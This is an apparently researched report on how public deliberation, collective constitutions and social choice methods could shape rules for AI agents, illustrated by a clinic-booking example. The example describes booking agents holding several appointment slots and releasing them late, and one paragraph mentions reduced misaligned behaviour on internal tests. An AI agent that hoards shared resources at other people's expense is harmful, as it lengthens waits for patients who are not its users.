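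In India the overlap was so large that some answers are hard to interpret. At least 11% supported both government rules and no rules for public places. Some may have had different situations in mind, and others may have tended to agree with whatever they were asked. Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* describes a "slight preference" in India for governments deciding about public places, but their lead over individuals was 2.7 points, or about seven people. The lab calls the sample representative, yet 62% were men, only 2% were 65 or older, and 63% lived in cities, although most people in India live in rural areas. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, but support for government rules in public places was almost twice as high in India as in the United States, a difference too large to dismiss because of these problems.

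After deliberating, American participants changed their views on some proposals more than on others. Support for workplaces and schools setting their own rules rose from 62.7% to 80.4%, and opposition fell from 20.6% to 8.5%. Support for having no rules in public places fell from 35.8% to 24.3%, while opposition rose by almost 17 points. Support for governments deciding about public places rose by 7.3 points, but the share of people with no opinion fell by 7.4 points and the average rating hardly changed. That looks more like undecided people making up their minds than opponents changing theirs. The lab found that participants and the control group held similar views beforehand, but its report on the American forum has no control figures for afterwards, so readers can't tell how much outside influences contributed to any of these changes.

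Americans seem to have wanted whoever is already responsible for a place to decide. At home, 83.5% wanted individuals to decide, and 15.2% supported governments doing so. At work or school, they preferred the institution, partly because of concerns about privacy and students cheating. On the street, which has no owner of that kind, they preferred individuals. Some distrusted the government's motives and competence or doubted that it could enforce any rule. Others said that people had developed manners for phones with cameras and would do the same for glasses. The wording probably also raised support for individuals, since the proposal was for them to decide "based on social norms and expectations", which is more appealing than letting them do as they like.

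If this pattern carried over to agents, most people would let a clinic limit how many of its slots an agent may hold. A clinic is more like a school than a street because it runs the service and can see when someone abuses it. The comparison is imperfect because a pupil has already accepted the school's authority, while a patient's agent may deal with dozens of clinics the patient never visits. If each clinic set its own limit, an agent could also still hold one slot at each of five clinics.

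The low support for companies is awkward for developers, who currently write most of the rules for agents. It is compatible with the Global Dialogues, in which most respondents placed the main responsibility for AI on its builders, ahead of users and regulators, because people can hold a company responsible for harm without wanting it to decide what counts as acceptable. Restaurant owners, for example, are liable for food poisoning, but a public body writes the hygiene rules. Similarly, 38% of respondents in the Global Dialogues agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their elected representatives, although only about a fifth of the Americans in the glasses forum would let the AI assistant set the rules in public. The samples and questions differ, and a person can also rate AI above politicians without wanting it in charge.

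### The questions nobody asked

Participants in these exercises were never asked whether an agent should hold back when serving its user would leave others worse off. Most questions were about what an agent may do for its user, what it may remember about her and when it must check with her. Only one of the proposals that CDDRL describes from the 2024 forum concerns how someone other than the user is treated. Participants found it more acceptable for an agent to help with a user's relationships if the other person knew about it.

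The organisers' aims partly explain this. Before the Industry-Wide Forum, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* said that the forum would improve "product market fit" by showing companies what users want from agents, build trust with users and help the industry develop common standards. These are reasonable aims for companies, but a patient who loses an appointment to somebody else's agent isn't a user they need to win over. Meta chooses topics for its own forums by asking whether an issue is significant, difficult and broad enough to affect more than one product, and slot-holding would meet those criteria. Outside experts vetted the Industry-Wide Forum's briefing for balance and accuracy, but a balanced and accurate briefing can still leave out an important question.

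Meta's summary of the 2024 forum calls the participants "Meta's users", although the lab recruited them as samples of the general population. The glasses proposals have a similar slant, with all three recording options written from the wearer's point of view. One has the glasses interrupt "my experience" to ask for permission. The list of possible decision-makers doesn't include bystanders or a vote by the people who share a street.

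Participants brought up other people anyway. In the glasses forum, many worried about bystanders who might not want to be recorded, and many thought people should get consent before recording in a shared space. So the shortage of evidence on affected people doesn't mean the public is indifferent to them. Schneiders and colleagues' workshops, where citizens described the good and bad effects of imagined agents on a community, suggest the same.

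Sponsorship might also have made participants warmer towards AI. In each of the nine countries where Meta's forums took place between 2023 and 2025, more people thought that AI had a positive impact on their lives after deliberating than before. In the United States, the figure rose from 38.2% to 47.2% in 2025. In Turkey, the share of participants who had used AI rose from nearly 70% to 84% after the 2024 forum, an increase that would suit a sponsor with an AI product. But learning about a technology may make people warmer towards it whoever pays for the forum. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* page describes a deliberative poll on government uses of AI, including refugee placement and parole decisions. Support grew there too as people learned more. The sponsors also published unwelcome answers, such as the 23.9% support for companies deciding about public places.

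The method can handle questions about society. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab has applied it to legislation, and its *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one such poll, on Colorado's AI law. For the town, organisers could show residents the table of waiting times and ask whether agents should be allowed to hold one slot, several slots for two hours, or an unlimited number. They could recruit some people who book by phone and let the groups add their own proposals. The answers would be more useful to the clinic than further evidence that people like to be in control.

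### Stated caution and actual use

Companies now sell agents with the powers that forum participants were wary of. OpenAI opened Dots to its $20 subscribers about a year after the Industry-Wide Forum. In 2025 the Global Dialogues found that hardly anyone let AI handle money for them. The sale of these agents does not by itself show that people say they are cautious and then buy whatever is convenient.

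The evidence for that is thin. A product launch shows what a company expects to sell, and a count of subscribers wouldn't show how many let the agent spend money without asking. American users also still approve a dot's purchases through OpenAI's wallet, which is close to what participants in the forum requested. What people do after months of use may be more revealing. In Anthropic's study of its coding agent, experienced users approved less but interrupted more, so they had changed how they supervised the agent without giving up control. Mistakes in code are often easy to reverse, though, and the same people might take longer to loosen their supervision of an agent handling a medical appointment.

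*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* found that people who had already used AI for a particular task wanted to automate more of it. Experience may reduce caution, or less cautious people may try AI first, and a single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

Frequent users of AI worry about it too. Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026), a poll by an American research organisation, found that 72% of Americans supported pausing or slowing AI development so that each new model could be evaluated more carefully. Support was higher, at 78%, among those who used AI most often.

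This needn't be hypocrisy, as the town's waiting times suggest. A patient who tells only her own agent to stop holding extra slots will wait 16 days instead of 14, but she will wait 10 if a rule stops every agent. She has good reason to vote for the rule and to let her agent keep holding extra slots until the rule passes. We would therefore learn little about which rules people want by counting how many use such agents.

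## How do developers turn public input into an agent's behaviour?

If residents voted to limit each agent to one slot, their agents would keep holding three until someone changed the models, the settings or the law. Developers have tried to connect public views to models, but so far mainly for chatbots. In the founding experiment, in 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic asked Americans to write rules for a chatbot and then trained a model on the result. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes each step, including where the researchers had to use their own judgement.

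### From statements to principles

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who resembled the US population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because pilot runs without this filter had produced poor data. The filter also removed people who are affected by AI but take no interest in it, which might include patients who still book appointments by phone.

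Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's short statements. Each person had to vote on 30 statements before adding any. The researchers supplied 21 of their own as examples, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing principles. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they judged irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot cannot report anything. An agent with an email account can, so the statement would now need serious debate.

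To choose among the 275 statements, the researchers used software to sort the voters into two groups of people with similar opinions, then multiplied the shares of each group that agreed with a statement. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed, the statement scored 0.72, just below the eventual cut-off of 0.723. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. This is only partly right, since a statement supported by the whole larger group would still fail if only half of the smaller group agreed. But a minority too small or scattered to form its own group could not block a statement in this way.

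Huang and colleagues based the cut-off on length, not on how much agreement a rule ought to have. Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so they took the most popular public statements until they also had 95, because they expected their training method to work best on a text of similar length. They merged overlapping statements and reworded them all as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Every principle counted equally, however much people cared about it, and the researchers left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

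### Training on a written constitution

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, turns a list of principles into behaviour in two steps. Suppose one principle reads "Choose the response that is most considerate of other patients", and a user asks a chatbot how to see a specialist sooner.

1. **Self-critique and revision.** The model drafts an answer, perhaps advising the user to book at three clinics and cancel two of the appointments later. It then receives an instruction to criticise the draft in the light of the principle and to rewrite it. The new answer might suggest booking one appointment and joining the other clinics' cancellation lists. The developer collects many revised answers and trains the model to produce answers like them straight away.
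2. **Reinforcement learning from AI feedback.** The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and an AI model picks the one that fits the principle better. The developer uses many of these choices to train a scoring system, then adjusts the model so that its answers score higher.

The second step replaces human raters with an AI judge, so a developer can reword a principle and generate new comparisons without hiring anybody. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* adds that the public can understand and debate a list of principles much more easily than the opaque choices of crowdworkers. But the AI judge still has to decide what "considerate" means in each comparison, so a model now has the discretion that human annotators had. Beltoft and colleagues point out that this feedback can only be as good as the model that supplies it.

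### How the public's model differed

The public's list of principles and Anthropic's shared about half their concepts. The public's put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and access for people with disabilities. It also tended to describe what an AI should do, whereas Anthropic's more often described what it should avoid.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each list and kept everything else the same, including the data and the random seed. They then tested both models on general knowledge and school mathematics, and paid people to chat with two models at once and choose the better response. The last two rows below use Elo ratings, a system from chess, with an existing Anthropic model set at zero.

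| Test | Public's principles | Anthropic's principles |
|---|---|---|
| **General knowledge (MMLU)** | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| **School mathematics (GSM8K)** | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| **Helpfulness (Elo)** | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| **Harmlessness (Elo)** | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The public's principles therefore did not reduce the model's ability. The gap in harmlessness was only just statistically significant, and a lead of 22 points means winning about 53% of comparisons. The paper's table labels this result "harmfulness" but its text discusses it as harmlessness, so the direction of the gap is a little uncertain.

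The clearest difference was in social bias. One test measured whether the models relied on stereotypes when a question gave too little information to answer it. The public's model showed less bias on all nine dimensions tested. The improvement was especially large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on access. The constitution is the most likely cause because nothing else differed between the models, but the researchers trained only one model on each constitution, so it is unclear how much the difference would vary if they repeated the training.

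The public's model was also more likely to answer factual questions that some people find controversial. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. It declined more often than the other model when asked for political opinions.

In one prompt, which resembled the problem of the appointment queue, a user complained about a shopper who had taken too many items to the express checkout. The model trained on Anthropic's principles declined to judge the shopper, and the model trained on the public's principles suggested giving people the benefit of the doubt. Friendliness and impartiality are popular qualities in a chatbot, but they don't lead it to object when somebody takes more than their share. The town would need a principle about queues, which nobody had asked the 1,002 participants to provide.

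Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well the model followed its constitution. In early 2025, *C3AI*, a study of how to write and evaluate constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained this way follows any particular principle. It also cites an earlier finding that a few general principles about the good of humanity make a model fairly harmless, while specific principles give finer control over what it does. Getting an agent to follow a limit on appointment slots requires that finer control.

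### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI asked people to judge answers rather than write rules. In May 2024 it published the first draft of its Model Spec, which it described as complementing its work on "collective alignment", its name for gathering a range of views on how models should behave (OpenAI, 2024). By February 2025 it was running pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and that August it published the results of an exercise of about the same size.

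OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed just over 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. All could read English. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers, explained their ranking and rated criteria for a good answer. They did not read the Model Spec.

To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec's rules. Its rankings agreed with participants' rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

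The 80% figure is weaker support for the Model Spec than it looks. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already learned from data on human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. Its rankings might often have matched those of participants even without the Model Spec. Having the same model rank the answers without the document would have shown how much the text contributed.

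OpenAI then looked for changes that would reduce the disagreements. In one method, a reasoning model proposed new wording and tested whether it made the ranking model agree more closely with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the participants' reasons and drafted changes. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as the importance participants would place on a user's indirect hints of suicide. But no researcher could read everything with many more participants. OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals against safety policy, practical constraints and product changes already under way.

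*Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), an account of the exercise by the consultancy OwnYourAI, gives the outcome for three proposals. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) matches that account.

| Proposal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Say that political content for a broad audience is allowed, whatever the topic or politician, unless it manipulates people by exploiting their characteristics** | Adopted | Clarified an existing rule |
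| **Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups** | Not adopted | Risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| **Allow erotica for consenting adults** | Deferred | Needed more research and safeguards |

The adopted change clarified an existing permission, while the public's more substantial requests were postponed or rejected. OpenAI had a good reason to refuse tailored political content, though the overall result could look like a company listening only when it already agrees. A participant who ranks answers to one request at a time sees a user who wants help with a leaflet, but can't see a million leaflets, each aimed at a different voter's fears. The same method would fail the town, because many people asked to rank four replies to a patient who wants an early appointment would probably choose the one that gets her seen soonest, as the prompt doesn't mention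 the other patients waiting.

OpenAI also never showed participants its final proposals, so it couldn't confirm that it had understood their views. In the follow-up *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) tried to record people's reasons more directly, using criteria that participants had rated or written for 986 prompts. For example, one criterion was to warn a manager about the legal risks of refusing to hire women. The longer version of the dataset keeps about 15 criteria per prompt, including ones that contradict each other. For a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to avoid religious commentary and another is to give the relevant Islamic context. The shorter version keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt, but Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the biases of the participants' dominant perspectives.

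They checked the criteria with 982 people, 297 of whom were new to the project. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about three quarters of comparisons. Criteria can therefore predict what a group will favour on average but are a poor guide to any one person's preferences. Each criterion applies to a particular situation, so it is easier to argue about and test than a broad principle.

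### How outside views reach the current documents

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lets a public vote decide what goes into its behaviour specification. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose changes, that dozens of employees have written parts of the text, and that a group from several departments approves the final version. Public feedback is a regular reason for revision, as are problems that staff discover, new safety policies and new products. OpenAI says it has made many changes in response to this feedback since 2024.

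Anthropic relies more on conversations with chosen groups. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) thanks external reviewers and lists several Claude models among its authors. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that the outside experts came from fields including law, psychology and philosophy. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes later discussions with people from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company hopes these discussions "might inform" the constitution and Claude's training and tests.

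Those discussions have already influenced an experiment on agents. Scholars of neuroscience and character suggested that people behave better when they have a mentor to turn to. Anthropic then gave Claude a tool it could use mid-task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude often used the tool just before a consequential action, and misaligned behaviour became markedly less common on several internal tests. Anthropic doesn't yet know whether the improvement came from the reminder or just from the pause. The scholars contributed an idea for helping an agent keep to its existing values.

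Anthropic has also collected views on a much larger scale. Its *Societal Impacts* reports that nearly 81,000 users described what they hope for and fear from AI, and that the company uses its research findings to change Claude's behaviour. Because all the participants used Claude, the exercise has the same gap as the forums on agents.

The form of Anthropic's constitution may make public input harder to use. In 2023 it was a list of principles, which public statements could replace item by item. The 2026 version is a long explanation of values and reasons, and *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses it to create training examples and rank responses. Askell and colleagues prefer good judgement to strict rules in most cases because rules often fail in unforeseen situations, though they accept that judgement is less predictable and harder to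 evaluate. They also wrote the document mainly for Claude, choosing precision over accessibility, whereas OpenAI says its Model Spec is mainly for human readers.

*Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* objects that much of the text is deliberately vague, so a great deal depends on a training process that Anthropic has published little about. This is a serious problem for participation, because a resident who persuaded Anthropic to add a sentence about fairness in queues couldn't predict how it would change a booking agent's behaviour. The addition might not apply to every agent either, since *Claude's Constitution* covers only Anthropic's mainline, general-access models, and some specialised models don't fully fit it. Lawfare also asked whether outsiders who examine the constitution will have any real authority to amend it.

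The companies also differ on whether a model should pursue society's goals. OpenAI treats benefiting humanity as its own goal and does not want its models to pursue it independently, because training them to disobey instructions OpenAI thought bad for society would mean settling moral questions for everyone. Askell and colleagues want Claude to benefit society as well as the people it works for. In the booking agent example, the goal of prompt care for everyone could enter OpenAI's document only as a limit or a default, while Anthropic's leaves the model more room to weigh it.

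### Living constitutions

Under Beltoft and colleagues' proposal for publicly backed national models, citizens would have a regular way to propose provisions for a model's constitution and challenge existing ones. A joint committee of developers and citizens would decide on these requests. The constitution would also record disagreement by giving each provision one of three labels.

- **Settled** provisions have broad agreement. Most should be in this group, including those based on human rights.
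- **Contested** provisions have a main wording and at least one minority wording, with a note of who proposed each and why. The minority wording is part of the constitution and has the same standing as the main one.
- **Underdetermined** provisions deliberately leave a matter open until someone uses the model in a particular place, for example because countries' laws conflict.

A provision counts as contested only if people still disagree about it after informed discussion, the disagreement divides social groups and not just individuals, and it concerns values. People might disagree in this way about whether a patient who may need treatment at either of two hospitals deserves a second slot. The main wording could then allow one slot per patient, and a minority wording from people with chronic illnesses could allow two. A dispute over whether holding slots lengthens the average wait wouldn't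 qualify, because that is a question of fact.

Recording the minority's wording makes it easier to adopt later, just as judges sometimes adopt an old dissenting opinion. It would also show whether a committee had overruled the same group in every revision. Beltoft and colleagues want the same body to draft both wordings, because otherwise the minority's version would probably be less well written.

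It is less clear what a model should do with a contested provision. They suggest that the model could present the range of reasonable views, follow the main wording unless a deployer chooses the alternative, or leave the decision to a person. A chatbot can easily present several views, but an agent at a booking page has to either hold the second slot or leave it. Only the last two options would help the agent, and leaving each decision to the patient would bring back the original problem.

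A simulation tested whether citizens acting in bad faith could fill the constitution with harmful provisions. In each round, 2% of the 1,000 simulated citizens proposed a provision. Honest committee members recognised a harmful provision 85% of the time, while dishonest members voted for it 95% of the time. The process counted as robust if, in at least 95% of runs, at least 90% of the adopted provisions were harmless.

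| What dishonest citizens did | Largest share of them the process withstood |
|---|---|
| **Proposed harmful provisions** | 55% |
| **Half did each** | 65% |
| **Flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement** | 80% |

The process remained stable when half of all citizens were dishonest. Developers held half the seats and were all assumed to be honest, and half of the citizens in the remaining seats were honest too, so about 75% of the committee acted in good faith. In a committee of 50, a harmful proposal would attract about 6 mistaken votes from honest members and 12 votes from dishonest ones, short of the 25 it needed to pass.

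This arithmetic depends heavily on the simulation's assumptions. Honest members made mistakes independently, so their mistakes rarely added up to a majority. If a misleading briefing fooled most of them, a harmful provision could pass even with no dishonest members. The simulation also gave every provision a hidden label, harmful or harmless, which honest members tried to detect. In the town, people of good faith disagree about whether a strict one-slot limit is harmful, and no hidden label shows who is right.

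A simulation like this is more useful for finding faults in a procedure than for showing that the procedure will work. The committee could handle 20 items per round, but citizens submitted 20 new proposals per round in addition to any challenges to existing provisions, so a backlog was unavoidable. Even with no dishonest citizens, an average of 465 items were still waiting at the end, a problem that anyone setting up a real committee could learn from. A trial with people and a model would be needed to find out how often citizens would act in bad faith and whether a model trained on the finished text would follow it.

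### What is harder for agents

Most of these methods compare one written answer with another, but an agent's task may involve fifty steps that each look acceptable and still cause harm together. For example, an agent might search five clinics' calendars and hold a slot at each while the user checks her diary, then release four of the slots too late for others to use. A judge that sees one step at a time would approve every step. Developers would need to train and test on whole tasks, including what happened to the clinics' calendars.

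Tools also make mistakes more serious. If a chatbot misunderstands "cancel my Tuesday", the user can correct it, but an agent may already have cancelled an appointment she waited four months for. In its guidance, OpenAI instructs models to favour reversible actions, keep their actions proportionate to the task and avoid unpleasant surprises. The model has to balance these aims against finishing the job quickly, and it rarely has full information about the user's situation or other safeguards.

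Deployers can also limit the effect of public input, because they can override the Model Spec's defaults. If the public persuaded OpenAI to have agents hold only one slot by default, a booking service could still instruct its agent to hold three. Only a hard rule would prevent that, and OpenAI reserves those mainly for serious dangers and illegal acts. OpenAI also warns that it is less likely to adopt public proposals that would change higher-level rules, so proposals have the best chance when they concern rules that deployers can easily override.

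People outside the conversation may be the hardest to include. Askell and colleagues want Claude to take into account the interests of people who are not its principals, such as third parties in the conversation. When an agent books medical appointments, it can easily recognise the receptionist who answers its email as a third party. It can only infer that there is a patient who will find no free slot tomorrow, because she never writes to it. Training examples would have to include people like her, with enough detail for the judge to notice what happens to them.

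### Asking before an irreversible action

Participants in several of the polls and surveys wanted an agent to ask before it took a risky or final step. A statement such as "The AI should ask before doing anything irreversible" would probably do well in a vote. Following the method of Huang and colleagues, a developer might turn it into "Choose the response that most asks for approval before irreversible actions". This wording sets no limit on how much the agent should ask. The judge would tend to pick whichever of two answers asks more, and the agent might learn to request approval even for a harmless step such as opening a calendar. Other principles might counteract this, but somebody would have to decide how much weight to give them.

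The rule also needs answers to several questions before an agent can follow it.

| Question | One possible answer for the booking agent |
|---|---|
| **Which actions are irreversible?** | Giving up an appointment, paying a fee that the clinic won't refund, and sending medical records |
| **For whom?** | For the user or for another patient |
| **Whom does the agent ask?** | The user about her own money and records, and the clinic about a second slot |
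| **How long does approval last?** | For the named action only, until midnight |
| **What if nobody replies?** | The agent keeps any existing appointment and lets new holds expire |
| **Who can relax the rule?** | The user for her own payments under $200, but not the booking company |

The second question changes the rule most. Holding a slot is reversible for the user, since her agent can release it at any time, but it may not be for other patients, because a specialist's idle hour can't be recovered. If "irreversible" refers only to the user, the agent can follow the rule and still produce the 14-day wait. If it also includes other patients, the user is the wrong person to ask, since she has an interest in saying yes.

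The fifth question involves a conflict between caution and usefulness. Suppose a cancellation opens a slot while the user is asleep, and the agent has ten minutes to claim it but must give up her present appointment to do so. Under the rule in the table, the agent does nothing and she waits another week. Some users would be grateful for that and others furious, and "ask first" doesn't settle which group the default should suit.

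What counts as a final step also depends on the clinic. A payment may be refundable until the day before the appointment and final after that. The agent would have to work out the deadline from the cancellation policy, and a developer would have to decide what the agent should do when the policy is unclear. The sensible default is to treat an action as irreversible until the agent has evidence that it isn't, although this means the agent will ask some unnecessary questions.

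With the methods used so far, the public would supply the popular sentence and company staff would fill in most of the table. Huang and colleagues suggest showing participants examples of how a model behaves and having them judge particular cases, which would shift some of this work to the public. Residents could watch the agent handle the cancellation at night, the non-refundable fee and the second hospital, and say what it should have done each time. Each case should also show how long the next patient in the queue waits, so that residents consider the agent's effect on her too.

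## How can conflicting views be combined into one rule?

Residents who watch the booking agent handle the same cases will disagree about what it should have done, and someone has to turn their answers into one rule. The same answers can produce different rules, depending on how that person counts them.

### Two votes on the booking agent

Suppose the town is choosing between three rules for agents: one slot per patient, several slots for up to two hours, or no limit. Three groups of equal size rank the rules as follows.

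| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Retired patients** | One slot | Two-hour holds | No limit |
| **Office workers** | Two-hour holds | No limit | One slot |
| **Shift workers** | No limit | One slot | Two-hour holds |

Shift workers can't check their phones at work, so two-hour holds would help everyone except them.

Retired patients and shift workers prefer one slot to two-hour holds. Retired patients and office workers prefer two-hour holds to no limit. Office workers and shift workers prefer no limit to one slot. Each rule therefore loses a vote against another by two to one, so there is no overall winner. This cycle appears only when the voters' preferences are combined. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) gives a similar example and points out that each voter's own preferences are consistent.

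Whoever sets the order of the votes can then choose the result, because the rule that enters last always wins. If the town first votes between one slot and two-hour holds, one slot wins but then loses to no limit. If it starts with two-hour holds and no limit, two-hour holds win but then lose to one slot.

Choosing several principles at once raises a different problem. Suppose the town needs five principles for the agent, and residents have written two separate lists of five. Of every 100 voters, 60 approve everything on the first list and nothing on the second, while the other 40 do the opposite. If the five principles with the most approvals win, all five come from the larger group's list, because each has 60 approvals and those on the other list have 40. Under a proportional method, each group's share of the five places should match its share of the voters as closely as possible, so the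 larger group gets three principles and the smaller group two. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) applies proportionality to the ranking of ideas.

### What social choice offers

*Social choice* is the formal study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) apply it to the whole life of an AI system and identify eight stages at which people could have a say. The booking agent examples are invented.

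| Stage | Possible decision about the booking agent |
|---|---|
| **Authorising the use** | Whether agents may book specialist appointments at all |
| **Collecting data** | Whether developers may train on patients' booking histories |
| **Labelling data** | Whether holding three slots counts as "considerate" |
| **Choosing the model's architecture** | Whether to accept a weaker model that uses less energy |
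| **Setting training objectives** | How much other patients' waiting times count |
| **Fine-tuning and alignment** | Which principles go into the constitution |
| **Evaluation and deployment** | How much longer the average wait may become before the agent fails its test |
| **Use** | Whether the agent must consult the clinic's rules before it books |

The exercises run by Anthropic and OpenAI dealt mainly with fine-tuning and alignment. By that stage, somebody has already decided to build the system and chosen its training data. Bachmann and colleagues accept that some other choices, such as the architecture, are too technical for most people to make directly, and suggest that civil society groups or regulators could represent the public in those decisions. They also warn that developers can easily use technical requirements as an excuse to ignore public opinion.

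Different decisions call for different methods. Choosing five principles from ten resembles electing a committee, which social choice theorists have studied for decades. For a number, such as how long a hold may last, Bachmann and colleagues suggest methods based on the median. Suppose five groups of equal size want maximums of 0, 1, 2, 6 and 72 hours. The average is 16.2 hours, but the last group could raise it to 145.8 by asking for 720 hours instead of 72. The median is two hours in both cases. If every group prefers limits closer to its own, two hours also beats any other limit in a head-to-head vote, so there is no cycle. The earlier cycle arose because the shift workers ranked the middle rule last.

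To judge whether a system responds fairly to people's preferences, Bachmann and colleagues treat it as a function:

f(*X*, *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ) = *Y*.

The rule can be written as a function that takes a request, *X*, and the preferences that *n* people or groups have stated, *P*₁ to *P*ₙ, and returns what the system does, *Y*. Social choice theory supplies properties that this function might have.

- **Anonymity.** The result doesn't depend on who holds which preference.
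- **Participation.** Nobody gets a worse result by stating their preferences than by staying away.
- **Unanimity.** If everyone prefers one available outcome to another, the system doesn't choose the worse one.
- **The majority criterion.** The same applies if more than half of the people prefer it.
- **Pareto efficiency.** The system doesn't choose an outcome if another is at least as good for everyone and better for somebody.
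- **Proportionality.** A group that makes up a certain share of the people can influence at least that share of the decisions.

A system can satisfy some of these properties without being fair. Bachmann and colleagues point out that a system that ignores everybody satisfies anonymity, because it treats them all equally. Anonymity may also be the wrong aim, because a patient with a suspected tumour has more at stake than one who needs a routine check. The majority criterion can be impossible to satisfy. In the town's vote on three rules, each rule has an alternative that two thirds of residents prefer, so the criterion would exclude all three.

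AI systems are too complex for anyone to prove that they always have these properties, so Bachmann and colleagues propose measuring how often the systems violate them. A tester could run the booking agent once with residents' preferences and once without, then check whether most residents preferred the second result. Nobody has yet built such a benchmark. It would need a reliable way to infer each resident's opinion of thousands of possible outcomes from a short statement.

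Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project, trained a model on principles from about 1,000 Americans. Bachmann and colleagues criticise its selection process because it gives no formal guarantees and isn't based on established results from social choice. The town's second vote supports their criticism. The project scored each statement by multiplying its approval rates in two opinion groups. In the town, every principle has the approval of all of one group and none of the other, so all ten tie at zero. Even in less extreme cases, the method doesn't guarantee any group a minimum number of principles.

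A guarantee about individual principles might not produce a constitution that people like. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), participants compared constitutions generated by two automated methods. They had little preference between the methods' principles when shown one at a time, but clearly preferred one method's constitutions as wholes. The town could therefore give both groups their fair share of principles and end up with a text that few residents want. *Beyond Preferences* recommends that the people concerned discuss and ratify a generated constitution before a developer uses it. A final vote on the whole text would be a sensible addition to any of these methods.

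Training then combines views again, often unintentionally. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains that training a model on many people's comparisons amounts to using the Borda count, a voting rule that awards points according to how highly each voter ranks an option. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) treats a constitution's principles as the voters, with each principle counting as a vote for whichever of two answers fits it better. Common training objectives can then produce a model that goes against the majority of the principles. So even a fair vote on the constitution wouldn't ensure that the agent balanced the principles fairly.

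### Majority, proportional and bridging methods

Majority rule is easy to understand and always gives an answer when there are two options, but it can leave a large minority with nothing. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) examine a way to protect minorities by letting each group block a share of the options roughly proportional to its size. If the town were considering ten rules, a group with 35% of the voters could block three of them, provided all its members disapproved of those three and preferred the other seven.

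Dong and colleagues tested several methods on OpenAI's CoVal dataset, in which people judged AI responses to ethical prompts. In 50 of 319 cases, accepting every response with majority approval let through at least one that a minority should have been able to block. In 52 cases, using only a minority veto let through a response that fewer than half the people approved of. The researchers then designed a rule that combines the two protections and proved that it avoids both faults.

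The drawback of vetoes depends on what happens when every option is blocked. In the town, agents can hold as many slots as they like until a rule passes, so patients who benefit from this could block each proposed limit and keep the present arrangement without ever winning a vote. To prevent this, the town would need to let groups block "no limit" too, and decide in advance what applies if no option survives.

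Proportional methods ensure that large minorities get some representation. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, compared methods for choosing a few opinions to represent a whole discussion. Their data came from online dialogues in which Americans wrote opinions about protest and voted on one another's. On the two most divisive questions, when five opinions were chosen at random, at least a fifth of participants approved of none of them. Choosing the most popular opinions did no better than random selection, and sometimes did worse, because it tended to pick several similar ones. When only two or three opinions could be chosen, proportional methods left the fewest people out.

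One of these methods aims at *justified representation*. With 100 voters and five places, it requires that among any 20 people who approve of the same opinion, at least one approves of something on the final list. This is a weak guarantee. In the town's second vote, one principle from the smaller list would satisfy it, even though the smaller group has 40% of the voters. A stricter version requires each chosen opinion to represent about the same number of people, here 20, which gives the expected split of three and two. Hafid and colleagues had to use a model to predict many of the missing votes, but they found the same pattern in complete data from an online citizens' assembly in the United Kingdom.

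A report on a discussion can include opposing opinions, but an agent has to choose between them when it acts. One of the town's three principles might require the agent to put its user first, while the other two require it to count every patient's wait equally. Somebody would still have to decide which takes priority, unless the constitution recorded the disagreement as a contested provision. The town could give a minority of 40% a proportional share only by dividing up the decision, for example by having six of its ten clinics adopt the majority's rule and four the minority's.

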